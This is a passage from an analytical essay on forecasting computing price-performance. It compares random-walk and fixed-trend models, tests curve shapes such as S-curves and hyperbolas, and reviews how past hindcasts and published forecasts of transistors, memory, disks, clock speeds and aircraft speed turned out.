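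Transistors were unusually steady. Among the 53 technologies in the study, those that improved faster also tended to be more volatile. A line fitted to all 53 gives a volatility of 0.40 for a drift like the transistor's. Memory chips (DRAM) had nearly the same drift, −0.45, but a volatility of 0.38. The same calculation for DRAM gives a median fall of 90-fold over ten years, with a range of about 6-fold to 1,300-fold.

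### Which model the prices resemble

If prices scatter around a fixed line, an unusually large fall one year tends to be followed by an unusually small one, because the price is returning to the line. Under the random walk, the size of one year's fall doesn't help predict the next.

This can be checked by measuring autocorrelation, the tendency of one period's deviation to resemble the previous period's. Farmer and Lafond use the equation

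y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

where v_t is the new shock in year t and θ is the share of last year's shock that recurs this year. A fixed line with independent scatter has a θ of −1, since each year's error disappears the next year. A simple random walk has a θ of 0. The estimates are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for memory chips and −0.15 for hard disks, all of which are much closer to the random walk.

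The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the price series in the study are too short for the standard tests to work well. Costs might also return to a fixed trend line so slowly that 38 years of data would barely show it. But a return that slow would do little to keep costs near the line in the short term, and the trend-stationary forecast is so precise because it assumes they stay near it.

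A chart can also roughly indicate whether errors are independent. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* compares two simulated series with the same average slope. The independent points often cross the trend line, while the random walk drifts away from it and crosses only occasionally. With 38 independent points, we would expect about 18 crossings. A price curve that spends a decade above its trend line and the next decade below it therefore suggests that errors persist.

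Positive autocorrelation makes forecasts less certain, because part of each shock repeats in the next period. Of the 45 improving technologies with usable estimates, 35 had a positive θ, and the average was 0.27. Some of this autocorrelation may come from recording prices as yearly averages, which makes a random walk look autocorrelated even when its shocks are independent.

With the transistor's θ of 0.19, the ten-year range widens from 28–790 to about 21–1,020. Farmer and Lafond needed a θ of 0.63 to match the size of the errors in forecasts they made from past data. With that value, the transistor range would be about 16–1,400. The median forecast is 148 in every case.

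### Why only the first and last points set the drift

Under the random walk, the forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the yearly changes. Each price in the middle of the series appears twice in this sum, once as the end of a change and once as the start of the next, and so cancels out. What remains is

estimated drift = (last value − first value) ÷ number of changes

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last transistor prices and the time between them, so deleting the 36 prices in between would not change it. Those prices still affect the estimated volatility, and therefore the width of the forecast range.

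This makes the choice of end points matter. If the first transistor price were wrong by a factor of two, the ten-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of 1.2. The same error in the last price would make the forecast wrong by a factor of 2.4, because the forecast also starts from that price. The price-performance charts are vulnerable to the same problem, since two computers from 1956 could differ 215-fold.

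If prices follow a random walk, a long, smooth-looking chart also gives a less precise estimate of the drift than it appears to. For transistors, the 95 percent range for the price's halving time is 1.2 to 1.6 years under the random walk, but 1.37 to 1.40 years under the fixed line, where every price helps to locate the slope. Standard software for fitting a straight line usually calculates the margin of error as if the deviations from the line were independent.

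Clements and Hendry tested how far off such a margin can be by simulating random walks that grew by an average of 2.5 percent per period for 100 periods, then fitting a line to each one. The typical reported standard error of the growth rate was 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied with a standard deviation of 0.51 percentage points, about 12 times as much. Someone relying on the reported error would have put the growth rate between 2.4 and 2.6 percent, when a fair range was about 1.5 to 3.5 percent.

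The opposite mistake, assuming a random walk when the data scatter around a fixed line, makes a forecaster too cautious. When the researchers simulated such data and treated it as a random walk, the reported standard error was ten times too large. But the central forecast is only slightly less accurate. For the ten-year transistor forecast, their formulas give a typical error of a factor of about 1.3 if the line is true but the forecaster assumes a random walk, compared with 1.2 if the forecaster uses the line. If the random walk is true, the typical error is a factor of about 3 using the line and 2.4 using the random walk. A forecaster who can't tell which model is right therefore risks less by assuming the random walk.

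### How a good fit can mislead

A high R-squared, which defenders of a trend often cite, barely distinguishes scatter around a fixed line from a random walk. R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line. With the transistor's drift and volatility, 38 years of scatter around a fixed line would give an R-squared of about 0.999, and a random walk would typically give about 0.995. Both would look almost perfectly straight on a chart, but the ten-year range is about 14 times as wide for the random walk.

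A regression on time can produce a moderate R-squared even when there is no trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks with no drift. The R-squared averaged about 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, and the standard tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. The deviations from the fitted line also formed wave-like patterns, although the underlying process had no cycles. Anyone who attributes waves around the computing curve to successive technologies should first check whether they are larger or more regular than a random walk would produce.

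The same problem arises when researchers compare two series that each follow a random walk. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long. They found a statistically significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs, using a test that should have had a false positive rate of 5 percent. To bring the rate down to 5 percent, they would have had to raise the threshold for the test statistic from about 2 to 11.2. When they regressed one random walk on five unrelated ones, the false positive rate rose to 96 percent and the average R-squared to 0.59.

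They recommended checking the Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures how closely neighbouring deviations from the fitted line resemble each other. It is about 2 if they are unrelated and close to 0 if they are nearly the same. In their view, a high R-squared with a low Durbin-Watson value is not evidence of a real relationship. They also advised researchers to repeat the analysis with changes instead of levels. In one study of British consumer spending, an equation for the levels had an R-squared of 0.99 and a Durbin-Watson value of 0.59. The same equation for yearly changes explained nothing, with an R-squared, corrected for the number of variables, of −0.03.

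Technology data often show this warning sign. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied 51 products and technologies whose costs fell as manufacturers made more of them, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* When they fitted cost directly to cumulative production, the Durbin-Watson value was lower than the R-squared in about half of the cases. Partly for this reason, they based their forecasts on yearly changes.

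The downward trend in transistor prices is statistically clear even under the random walk, where the drift of −0.50 a year is more than 12 times its standard error of 0.04. A random walk with the same yearly shocks but no drift would be extremely unlikely to produce a fall of about 100 million-fold in 37 years. The high R-squared is misleading mainly when it is taken as evidence of how closely future prices will follow the line.

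### How many trials there have been

A long record seems convincing partly because the trend has held through so many tests, but people count the tests differently. A commenter on *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* counted about 25 for Moore's law and four for Robin Hanson's model, which compares the great accelerations in economic growth. The commenter thought this difference mostly explained why people had more confidence in Moore's law. Another objected that Hanson's model includes Moore's law in its data and so must have at least as many tests. A third replied that each test of Hanson's model is a whole period of growth or a transition between periods, however many measurements each period contains.

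The data behind the computing curve can similarly be counted as 49 machines on Kurzweil's 2001 chart, some 25 doublings by the commenter's count, or five technologies. The right count depends on the claim. The 49 machines are relevant to how far an individual machine typically falls from the curve. Counting doublings can overstate the evidence for the growth rate, because a faster trend produces more of them in the same time, whether or not its yearly changes are any steadier. The only evidence on whether growth will continue through the next change of technology is the few earlier changeovers.

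If deviations from a fixed line are independent, quadrupling the number of machines on the chart halves the uncertainty about the line's slope. Under the random walk, adding machines between the same two dates doesn't improve the estimate of the drift. Monthly transistor prices would have provided 444 changes instead of 37, but the estimate would still depend only on the first and last prices. Halving its uncertainty would take a record four times as long, or 148 years.

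Between these extremes, each new machine supplies some information but partly repeats the last. Granger and Newbold noted that when neighbouring values are very similar, a 21st observation adds very little to the first 20. A formula they quote from the statistician Maurice Kendall can be adapted to give a rough effective number of observations:

effective number = n × (1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ)

Here n is the actual number and φ is the correlation between neighbouring deviations.

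| Correlation between neighbours | Effective number among 49 machines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3 |

The formula is unreliable when the correlation is close to 1, but it shows how quickly correlation weakens the evidence. If machines built around the same time tend to fall above or below the curve together, 49 of them might locate the curve no more precisely than five independent ones would.

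### When separate projects strengthen the evidence

The separateness of the projects is in one respect a strength of the curve, though the objection treats it as a weakness. If three people independently describe the same car leaving a crime scene, their evidence is much stronger than one person's. If two of them only heard the description from the third, their combined evidence is hardly stronger.

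Suppose a real trend would put 70 percent of machines within a factor of about three of the curve. If price-performance were instead unrelated to a machine's date and equally likely to fall anywhere on a chart spanning fifteen powers of ten, only about 1 in 15 machines would land that close. Each machine near the curve therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the trend by about ten, and three independent machines multiply them by about a thousand. If the three ratings all contain the same mistake, however, they might provide no more evidence than one machine would.

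When data points come from different teams, countries and technologies, it is less likely that a single mistake or one company's policy produced the whole pattern. Shared data, such as the ratings Nordhaus took from Moravec, weaken this protection, because one person's errors can then affect the figures for machines from unrelated companies.

The evidence is also weaker if someone chose the curve to fit the machines. A curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through any three points, so those points can't also test it. Kurzweil's formula had several adjustable constants, and he chose its general form after seeing the data. The remaining machines on his chart still provide some support, but those built after 2001 provide a fairer test because he chose the formula before they existed.

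Independent machines are better evidence that prices fell than that they will keep falling at the same rate. Under the random walk, 49 accurate measurements would show the path computing took, including its lucky and unlucky shocks, but would not reduce future shocks. Even with perfect knowledge of the drift, the ten-year range for transistors would narrow only from 28–790 to about 34–660.

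## Whether an exponential fits better than other curves

In both the fixed-line and random-walk models, computing improves at a constant average rate, so the trend is straight on a logarithmic scale. But a curve that bends on that scale may fit the same machines just as well, and the choice of curve can affect a forecast for ten or twenty years ahead more than random shocks do.

### Different curves through the same points

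An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it nears its ceiling. When a technology has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the exponential path it started on. That gap is too small to see among machines that often differ from the trend by a factor of two or more. If the technology's early doubling time was two years, it then takes about 13 years to climb ninefold, from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths, while the exponential would have risen 81-fold.

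Forecasters can also disagree about whether to plot costs against time or total production. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, the two laws fitted past data equally well. They would do so wherever production grew exponentially, because each doubling would then take the same number of years. If production later grew more slowly, only Wright's law would predict slower progress.

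People looking at similar charts of computing describe different shapes. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's blog post, says that a general capability such as computation "tends to follow a pure exponential" that bridges many S-curves. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* describes an upward bend.

### Penalties for extra constants

Giving a curve another adjustable constant never makes its best fit worse, so closeness of fit always favours the more complicated curve. Philosophers traditionally held that the data could not settle a curve's form, and that people had to fall back on simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) that the data can help after all. They relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu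 Akaike, which gives each type of curve a score:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable constants, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the best-fitting version of the curve were true. The type of curve with the lowest score should predict new data best. A flexible curve partly fits the random noise in the sample, which makes it look more accurate than it is, and the 2k term corrects for the average size of this effect. A common alternative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces 2k with k × ln n, where n is the number of data points.

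A curve that uses one extra constant to bend needs to fit Kurzweil's 49 machines only slightly better than a straight line to be preferred. It gets the better AIC if it reduces the average squared error by more than 4 percent, and the better BIC if the reduction is more than about 8 percent. Both calculations treat the machines as independent. If neighbouring machines were so similar that the 49 carried only as much information as five independent ones, the curve would have to reduce the average squared error by 33 percent to get the better AIC.

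A more direct check is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see which predicts the hidden points best. Hiding machines at random is too easy a test of forecasting, because any smooth curve that passes through the machines from 1964 and 1966 can predict one from 1965. Hiding the latest years is a better test, but a few decades of data allow only one or two such tests at the horizons that matter.

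Neither method can find a good curve that nobody proposed. Akaike's score also estimates how well a curve would predict more machines from the same years, but a forecaster wants to know about 2030. In *Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to background facts. Here, those facts would include how small a transistor can get before it leaks current, and a scoring formula can't supply them.

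### A single break or a steady bend

Kurzweil's doubling times shortened steadily over the twentieth century, but the fullest study of the period found a much less regular pattern. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, extended his earlier data to cover 1850 to 2006. Using 235 observations, he fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of the cost of computing, and let the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that.

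The table converts his slopes into doubling times for the computing that a dollar buys. The last column shows the doubling time that Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Gain per decade | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 91-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 70-fold | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
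| 1965–1975 | 38-fold | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 9-fold | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 1,700-fold | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 440-fold | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Before 1945, the cost of computing fell by only about 0.6 percent a year, with a standard error of 1 percent, so Nordhaus could not distinguish the trend from no progress. A statistical test put the most likely date of the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well. He found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them.

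After the war, progress slowed for three decades and then sped up sharply. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, each more than six times its standard error. The other changes could be noise, and their timing depends on the method. When Nordhaus instead compared the typical machine of each decade, the slow period began earlier and was milder. He could not explain the slowdown.

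The same data look more like Kurzweil's curve when they are divided into fewer periods. Nordhaus's average rates imply a doubling time of 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and 1.1 years after 1980. Since there was almost no progress before that, a reader could reasonably call this steady acceleration, but probably wouldn't after seeing the more detailed table above.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the most careful test of steady acceleration. It uses data from Koh and Magee, who had fitted straight lines to six measures: storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only machines that set a record, so their data describe the frontier. They compared four curves and allowed for correlation between neighbouring deviations from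 each curve.

| Curve | Adjustable constants | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Constant |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Changes once |
| Double exponential | 5 | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero |

(Two of the constants in each case describe the scatter.) The hyperbola comes from a formula that includes the ordinary exponential as a special case:

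y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, y becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. A λ of −0.1, for example, would shorten it by about eight months per decade.

For all six measures, λ was negative and statistically significant, and the two-piece exponential fit better than the plain one. This is strong evidence against a constant doubling time over the whole period, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative curve. Compared with the hyperbola, the two-piece exponential had a better BIC in five of the six cases and the double exponential had a worse one in four, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to rank the curves. They also warned that a curve's fit to past data is an unreliable guide to how well it will predict, even with a penalty for extra constants.

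Extrapolating Kurzweil's doubling times shows how far these curves diverge. He gave a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950, whose midpoint is 1930, and one year for 2001. If the doubling time kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would reach zero in about 2036 and computing would become infinitely cheap. If it kept shrinking by the same percentage, it would be about seven months in 2036. If the trend were a two-piece exponential whose only break came during the war, the doubling time would stay constant after the break.

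A hyperbola has to fail before its end date, because it would reach an infinite value then, which is physically impossible. The end dates that Nagy and colleagues estimated were also too uncertain to be useful.

The argument that the doubling time has shrunk steadily depends heavily on unreliable data from before 1945. Without that data, it has to rest on the decades after the war, in which Nordhaus found a long slowdown and then one clear acceleration. The shape of the chart is therefore not a good enough reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking.

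### S-curves in chip density

Chip density, the number of transistors on a given area of silicon, can follow a different curve from price-performance, which also depends on the cost of silicon and the speed of each transistor.

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied the densest chip Fairchild or Intel made each year from 1959 to 2013. They measured density rather than the number of transistors per chip because manufacturers can also add transistors by making a chip bigger. The area of the leading chips doubled every 8.3 years, while the number of transistors on them has doubled about every 25 months since the early 1970s. Larger chips therefore account for roughly a quarter of the growth in transistor count, on a logarithmic scale.

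They first fitted a two-piece exponential to density, with doubling times of 17 months until 1973 and 33 months afterwards. It scored −26 on Akaike's criterion corrected for small samples, where lower is better. The sum of two S-curves scored −40. Each S-curve took 9.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, and the midpoints were in 1979 and 2008. If the assumptions behind the score hold, the gap of 14 is decisive in favor of the S-curves.

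Six S-curves fit better still, with a score of −46. In this version, density repeatedly rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel matched the S-curves to inventions such as the silicon gate and printing with deep ultraviolet light.

The case against a smooth exponential is good, because the two-piece version underestimated the density of every chip after 1999. The case for exactly six waves is weaker, because six S-curves have 18 adjustable constants and the data contain at most one chip per year. Burg and Ausubel argued that they limited overfitting by estimating the timing of the waves directly from the data, but constants estimated from the same data still fit its noise. Their method of finding waves also favoured level stretches, so it may have turned some ordinary slow years into plateaus.

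The second S-curve has a ceiling of about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. The H100 would not have counted in the data, because another company made it. Its density is also compatible with the theory, because Burg and Ausubel expected one or two more waves before density levelled off, though they called this extrapolation speculative. But if a new wave can always follow the last, the fitted ceiling is little help in predicting how dense chips will become.

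### Slower progress since 2005

Memory prices stopped following their exponential trend before processor prices did. For 20 years, DRAM makers released a chip with four times the capacity every three years. In 1998 the doubling time lengthened from 18 months to two years, and capacity doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) found that DRAM and SRAM, another type of memory, had both stopped getting cheaper at their old rates. Hard disk prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011.

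One study concluded that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but a later study covering more machines found that processors had already been improving more slowly for years.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched the prices of ordinary processors (CPUs) to their results on four standard tests, with between 204 and 299 observations per test. They also analysed the prices and theoretical speeds of 470 graphics chips (GPUs). Like Nordhaus, they fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of cost, allowing the slope to change in 2005 and 2015. They measured slopes in base-10 logarithms, so their percentages look much smaller than his. The table gives the number of years the cost of computing took to halve.

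| Chips and test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four tests | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| CPUs, running many whole-number tasks at once | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The 21-year figure is misleading on its own because the cost rose after 2015 on one of the four tests, which times single tasks involving decimals. Without that test, the average halving time is about eight years. The GPU estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent range of 2.7 to 6.0 years, but the slowdown after 2015 is statistically significant.

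Coyle and Hampton summarised their results as a slowdown since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their figures for the cost of CPU computing contradict this, since the halving time more than doubled after 2005. It also roughly doubled then in all three of their indexes that combine CPUs with GPUs. The slowdown after 2015 depends on how much weight the GPUs get. The combined cost halved every 16 years after 2015 if the GPUs' share of computing grew slowly, and every 3.6 years if it grew quickly.

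Coyle and Hampton chose the break dates themselves. They picked 2005 because shrinking transistors stopped bringing the same power savings around then, and 2015 for roughly equal spacing. Different dates would give somewhat different rates. Coyle and Hampton also priced chips, while Nordhaus priced whole computers, so joining the two series would be risky. Still, both kinds of chip improved more slowly at the end of the period than earlier, and a continuing upward bend would require them to improve faster.

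### Tenfold or thousandfold by 2030

In 2023, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compared a tenfold improvement by 2030 under exponential growth with a thousandfold improvement under super-exponential growth. The table shows the improvement that other rates would give over the same seven years.

| Assumption | Gain, 2023–2030 |
|---|---|
| CPUs at their average rate for 2015–2022 | 1.3-fold |
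| GPUs at their rate for 2015–2022 | 3.7-fold |
| GPUs at their rate for 2006–2015 | 10-fold |
| Nordhaus's average for 1945–2006 | 27-fold |
| Nordhaus's fastest decade, 1985–1995 | 180-fold |
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 260-fold |
| The post's bending curve | 1,000-fold |

The tenfold forecast matches the pace at which graphics chips improved before their slowdown, so it is already fairly optimistic. A thousandfold gain would require price-performance to double about every eight and a half months, faster than in any decade that Nordhaus measured.

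According to the post, anyone who used an exponential for ten-year forecasts during the last century would have been consistently wrong. Nordhaus's rates support a milder version of this claim. A forecaster who extended the previous decade's rate would have been too optimistic in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995, by at most about a factor of four, and too pessimistic in 1945 and 1985, by much more. In 1985, the forecast would have been a ninefold gain over the next decade, but the actual gain was 1,700-fold. Such large accelerations were rare and came at irregular times.

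The post also described recent machines as essentially on Kurzweil's trend, but its example, AMD's RX 7600, was roughly 100 times below the curve. The $270 graphics card performs 21.5 trillion operations a second, or about 80 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 11,000 trillion for 2023 and had reached the card's level in 2016.

Part of the gap depends on which operations one counts. A commenter pointed out that Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 82 trillion general-purpose operations a second but 661 trillion of the simpler 8-bit operations that AI programs can use. Counting the 8-bit operations instead raises the card's price-performance eightfold, almost as much as the exponential forecast predicts for seven years of progress. The most generous count, which assumes the card can also skip some multiplications by zero, gives about 830 trillion operations a second per $1,000,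 still only a thirteenth of what Kurzweil's formula predicts.

The forecasts can also be compared with later prices. AMD's RX 9060 XT went on sale in June 2025 for $299, with a peak speed of 25.6 trillion operations a second. At the same price per unit of speed, a card as fast as the RX 7600 would cost about $250. It should have cost about $140 by then on the tenfold path, and about $40 on the thousandfold path. For December 2026, halfway to 2030, the forecast prices are about $85 and $9. No new card that fast sells for close to $9. AMD's newer card gained more than this comparison suggests on the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, so the tenfold forecast could still come true on that measure.

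Prices could also fall without the chips improving. One commenter cited reports that profit made up 80 to 90 percent of the price of Nvidia's AI chips, which would allow a five- to tenfold price cut. Another replied that AMD had earned only $0.4 billion in operating profit on revenue of $23 billion in 2023, so it could hardly lower the price of the card in the example. Price cuts that come out of profits also can't sustain an exponential for long, because they can't be repeated.

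The second commenter, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware to argue that progress was slowing. Starting in 1997, successive hundredfold gains in price-performance took six, nine and 11 years, with the last ending at the RX 7600. These periods imply doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. If the next hundredfold gain takes 13 years, the improvement by 2030 will be about 12-fold. At least one price on the list is doubtful, but Coyle and Hampton also found a slowdown.

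### What survives the choice of curve

All the curves fitted to price-performance show very rapid progress since the Second World War. In Nordhaus's data, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of almost three trillion between 1945 and 2006, doubling about every 1.5 years on average. Fitting a straight line, a bent line or a chain of S-curves on a log scale would not change that total much, because any reasonable fit has to pass near the same data points.

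Nordhaus, Nagy and colleagues, and Coyle and Hampton all found that the doubling time was not constant, though they used different methods and mostly different periods. An exponential therefore describes an average rate, which depends on the year the series begins. Nordhaus's doubling time is 1.5 years if the series begins in 1945 and 3.6 years if it begins in 1850.

The upward bend is not a reliable guide to the future either. Progress sped up after 1945 and again after 1985, but it has slowed since 2005. Estimates of a hyperbola's end date or an S-curve's ceiling are even less reliable, because they depend on the part of the curve that nobody has observed yet.

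A forecaster can still use the range of past rates. Over ten years, price-performance would improve about 6.5-fold at the recent pace of graphics chips and about 110-fold at the average pace since the war. The higher figure is 17 times the lower, even before allowing for random shocks.

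## How forecasts from these trends have fared

A curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Researchers can test its predictions with a hindcast, a forecast made as if from a past date using only the data available then. A published forecast provides a stricter test once its target date arrives, because the forecaster couldn't adjust the method after seeing the result.

### Forecasts from six years of prices

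Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on the prices of 53 technologies. For each technology, they took six consecutive annual prices, which contain five yearly changes, and assumed that the average change would continue. They compared this forecast with every later price they had, then moved forward a year and started again. The 38 years of transistor prices produced 528 forecasts. All 53 technologies together produced 8,212, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

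The evidence is more limited than those numbers make it look. Forecasts that start a year apart share most of their data, and a single 79-year series on American milk accounts for a third of the 8,212 forecasts. Thirty-nine of the technologies are chemicals or metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium, and only four are electronic hardware (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes). Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by running the same procedure on simulated prices. They also tried giving every technology equal weight, which made no qualitative difference.

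The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate a random walk implies, but with independent shocks, the model predicted an average squared error only about half the actual one. Farmer and Lafond closed the gap by raising the autocorrelation, θ, to 0.63. They chose this value to match the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence for the model. The match across horizons is better evidence, because they could not tune one constant separately for each of 20 horizons.

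The table shows what the adjusted model implies for transistors. A typical error here is one standard deviation.

| Years ahead | Median fall in price | Typical error from six years of prices | Typical error from 17 years of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 148-fold | Factor of 5.5 | Factor of 3.6 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 23 | Factor of 8.8 |

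A 23-fold error sounds disastrous, but at the average rate it equals about six years of progress in a 20-year forecast.

Forecasts based on longer price histories were more accurate, by about as much as expected if each technology's volatility and average rate of progress stayed constant. If rates had often changed permanently, old prices would have misled the forecaster. At long horizons, progress tended to be slower than predicted, but up to 11 years ahead this bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

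None of these forecasts used knowledge of engineering. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology "has its own story", with its own causes in any given year, but their method uses none of this information. Its success is evidence against the claim that separate engineering efforts make a price trend useless for prediction.

They also published a forecast of future solar panel prices. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, their central forecast of an average 10 percent decline a year implies about 45 cents in 2019. The actual price was slightly lower, at under 40 cents.

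### The 13 technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement. These included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear power rose by about 14 percent a year on average in their data. They judged improvement from each technology's complete price history, which no forecaster at the time could have seen.

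They did not report a test with the 13 missing technologies restored, but the lengths of the price series allow a rough estimate of the effect. Restoring those technologies would add about 1,650 forecasts to the 6,391. If the added forecasts' squared errors, relative to each technology's volatility, were twice as large as the others', the typical error would rise by about 10 percent. If they were five times as large, it would rise by about 35 percent.

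The smaller figure seems more plausible because the method extends whatever happened in the previous five years, rather than assuming improvement, so it can handle a price that fluctuates without a trend. Leaving out the 13 therefore probably makes the error estimates only modestly too low.

The test for improvement does more to bias the data toward progress that continues once it has begun, because a technology that improved for a decade and then got worse could fail the test and be dropped. Forecasters should worry about exactly that case. The original 66 were not a random sample either. Lafond and colleagues, who reused most of the data, warned of a strong sample bias because the series came from published studies of falling costs. Researchers have less reason to publish such a study about a product that never got cheaper.

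### Forecasts from cumulative production

Lafond and colleagues used 51 of the technologies to test whether total past production predicts costs better than time does. They gave the production method an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. It still predicted costs only slightly better, and the two methods' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

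The results are so close because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate, which makes it almost interchangeable with time as a predictor. One year's output adds little to a large total, so booms and slumps mostly average out. For hard disks, the standard deviation of yearly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.31 for annual production and 0.13 for cumulative production.

Accounting for how much computer hardware was produced reduced the unexplained yearly variation in cost from 0.24 to 0.23 for transistors, left it at 0.38 for memory chips, and raised it from 0.31 to 0.36 for hard disks.

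These tests can't show whether time or production matters more, because the two rose together. The distinction would start to matter if chip production stopped growing exponentially.

### Clock speeds, memory and disks

Averages over many technologies can hide individual failed forecasts, and computing has had several. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) included a projection of processor clock speeds from 2001 to 2016, taken from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and fell far short of the projection.

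Extrapolating from past clock speeds would also have failed badly. Speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2001, doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, processors would have reached 180 gigahertz in 2016, but speeds levelled off at about 3.5 gigahertz, roughly a fiftieth of that. The roadmap came from people in the industry who wanted to meet its targets, but that didn't help once heat became the limit.

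Progress in memory slowed more gradually. At one doubling every 18 months, the capacity of a DRAM chip would have doubled eight times between 1998 and 2010. Manufacturers managed about five doublings, so the forecast would have been eight times too high. An error of that size over 12 years is unremarkable for a technology whose progress is as uneven as memory's. Prices of SRAM, the faster and more expensive type, fell most sharply in the 1980s.

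Disk prices departed from their trend for a different reason. They had fallen exponentially for about 30 years before the 2011 Thai floods hit the factories. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat until at least 2014. The Technium puts the earlier improvement at about 40 percent a year. After two and a half years, a company that had budgeted for this rate would have got less than half the storage it expected for its money. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that some computing providers struggled to offer the low prices they had planned.

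The setback in disk prices lasted after the factories reopened, as it would in a random walk. If prices had scattered around a fixed line, they should have returned to it. The setback also hit several manufacturers at once, so having many separate suppliers gave buyers little protection.

Even within the chip industry, some trends gave poor forecasts. In 1975 Moore extrapolated the diameter of silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips, to nearly two metres in 2000. He did it to show how ridiculous extrapolation could be, and wafers reached only 30 centimetres. The extrapolation of components per chip was much more accurate over the same period, although the same companies were responsible for both trends.

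The main alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts, whose record is also mixed. The Technium recounts a 1964 panel where chip executives made ten-year forecasts. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer. Moore thought this was absurd, but the industry achieved it. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the whole industry to make 750 million gates a year. Moore considered this perceptive, but it turned out to be far too low. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

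### The 1953 air-speed curve

Aircraft speed is a useful comparison for computing because its trend also came from rival teams using very different designs. In 1953 the US Air Force's research office plotted the fastest flights since the Wright brothers. The Technium, drawing on Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, reports that the curve, when extended, reached orbital speed within four years and pointed to a Moon trip soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Many enthusiasts had not expected a landing before 2000.

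A straight line on a logarithmic scale would not have predicted orbital speed by 1957, although the story is often told as a triumph for extrapolation. The aircraft speed record rose from 60 kilometres per hour in 1905 to 1,215 in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. Orbital speed is about 28,000 kilometres per hour, and the four and a half further doublings needed to reach it would have taken until about 2003. Starting the trend from the Wrights' 6.8 kilometres per hour in 1903 moves the date to about 1983. To reach orbital speed by 1957, the curve had to bend sharply upward, with speed doubling every 11 months.

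That pace could not last. Continuing it from 1957 would have taken vehicles to the speed of light around 1970.

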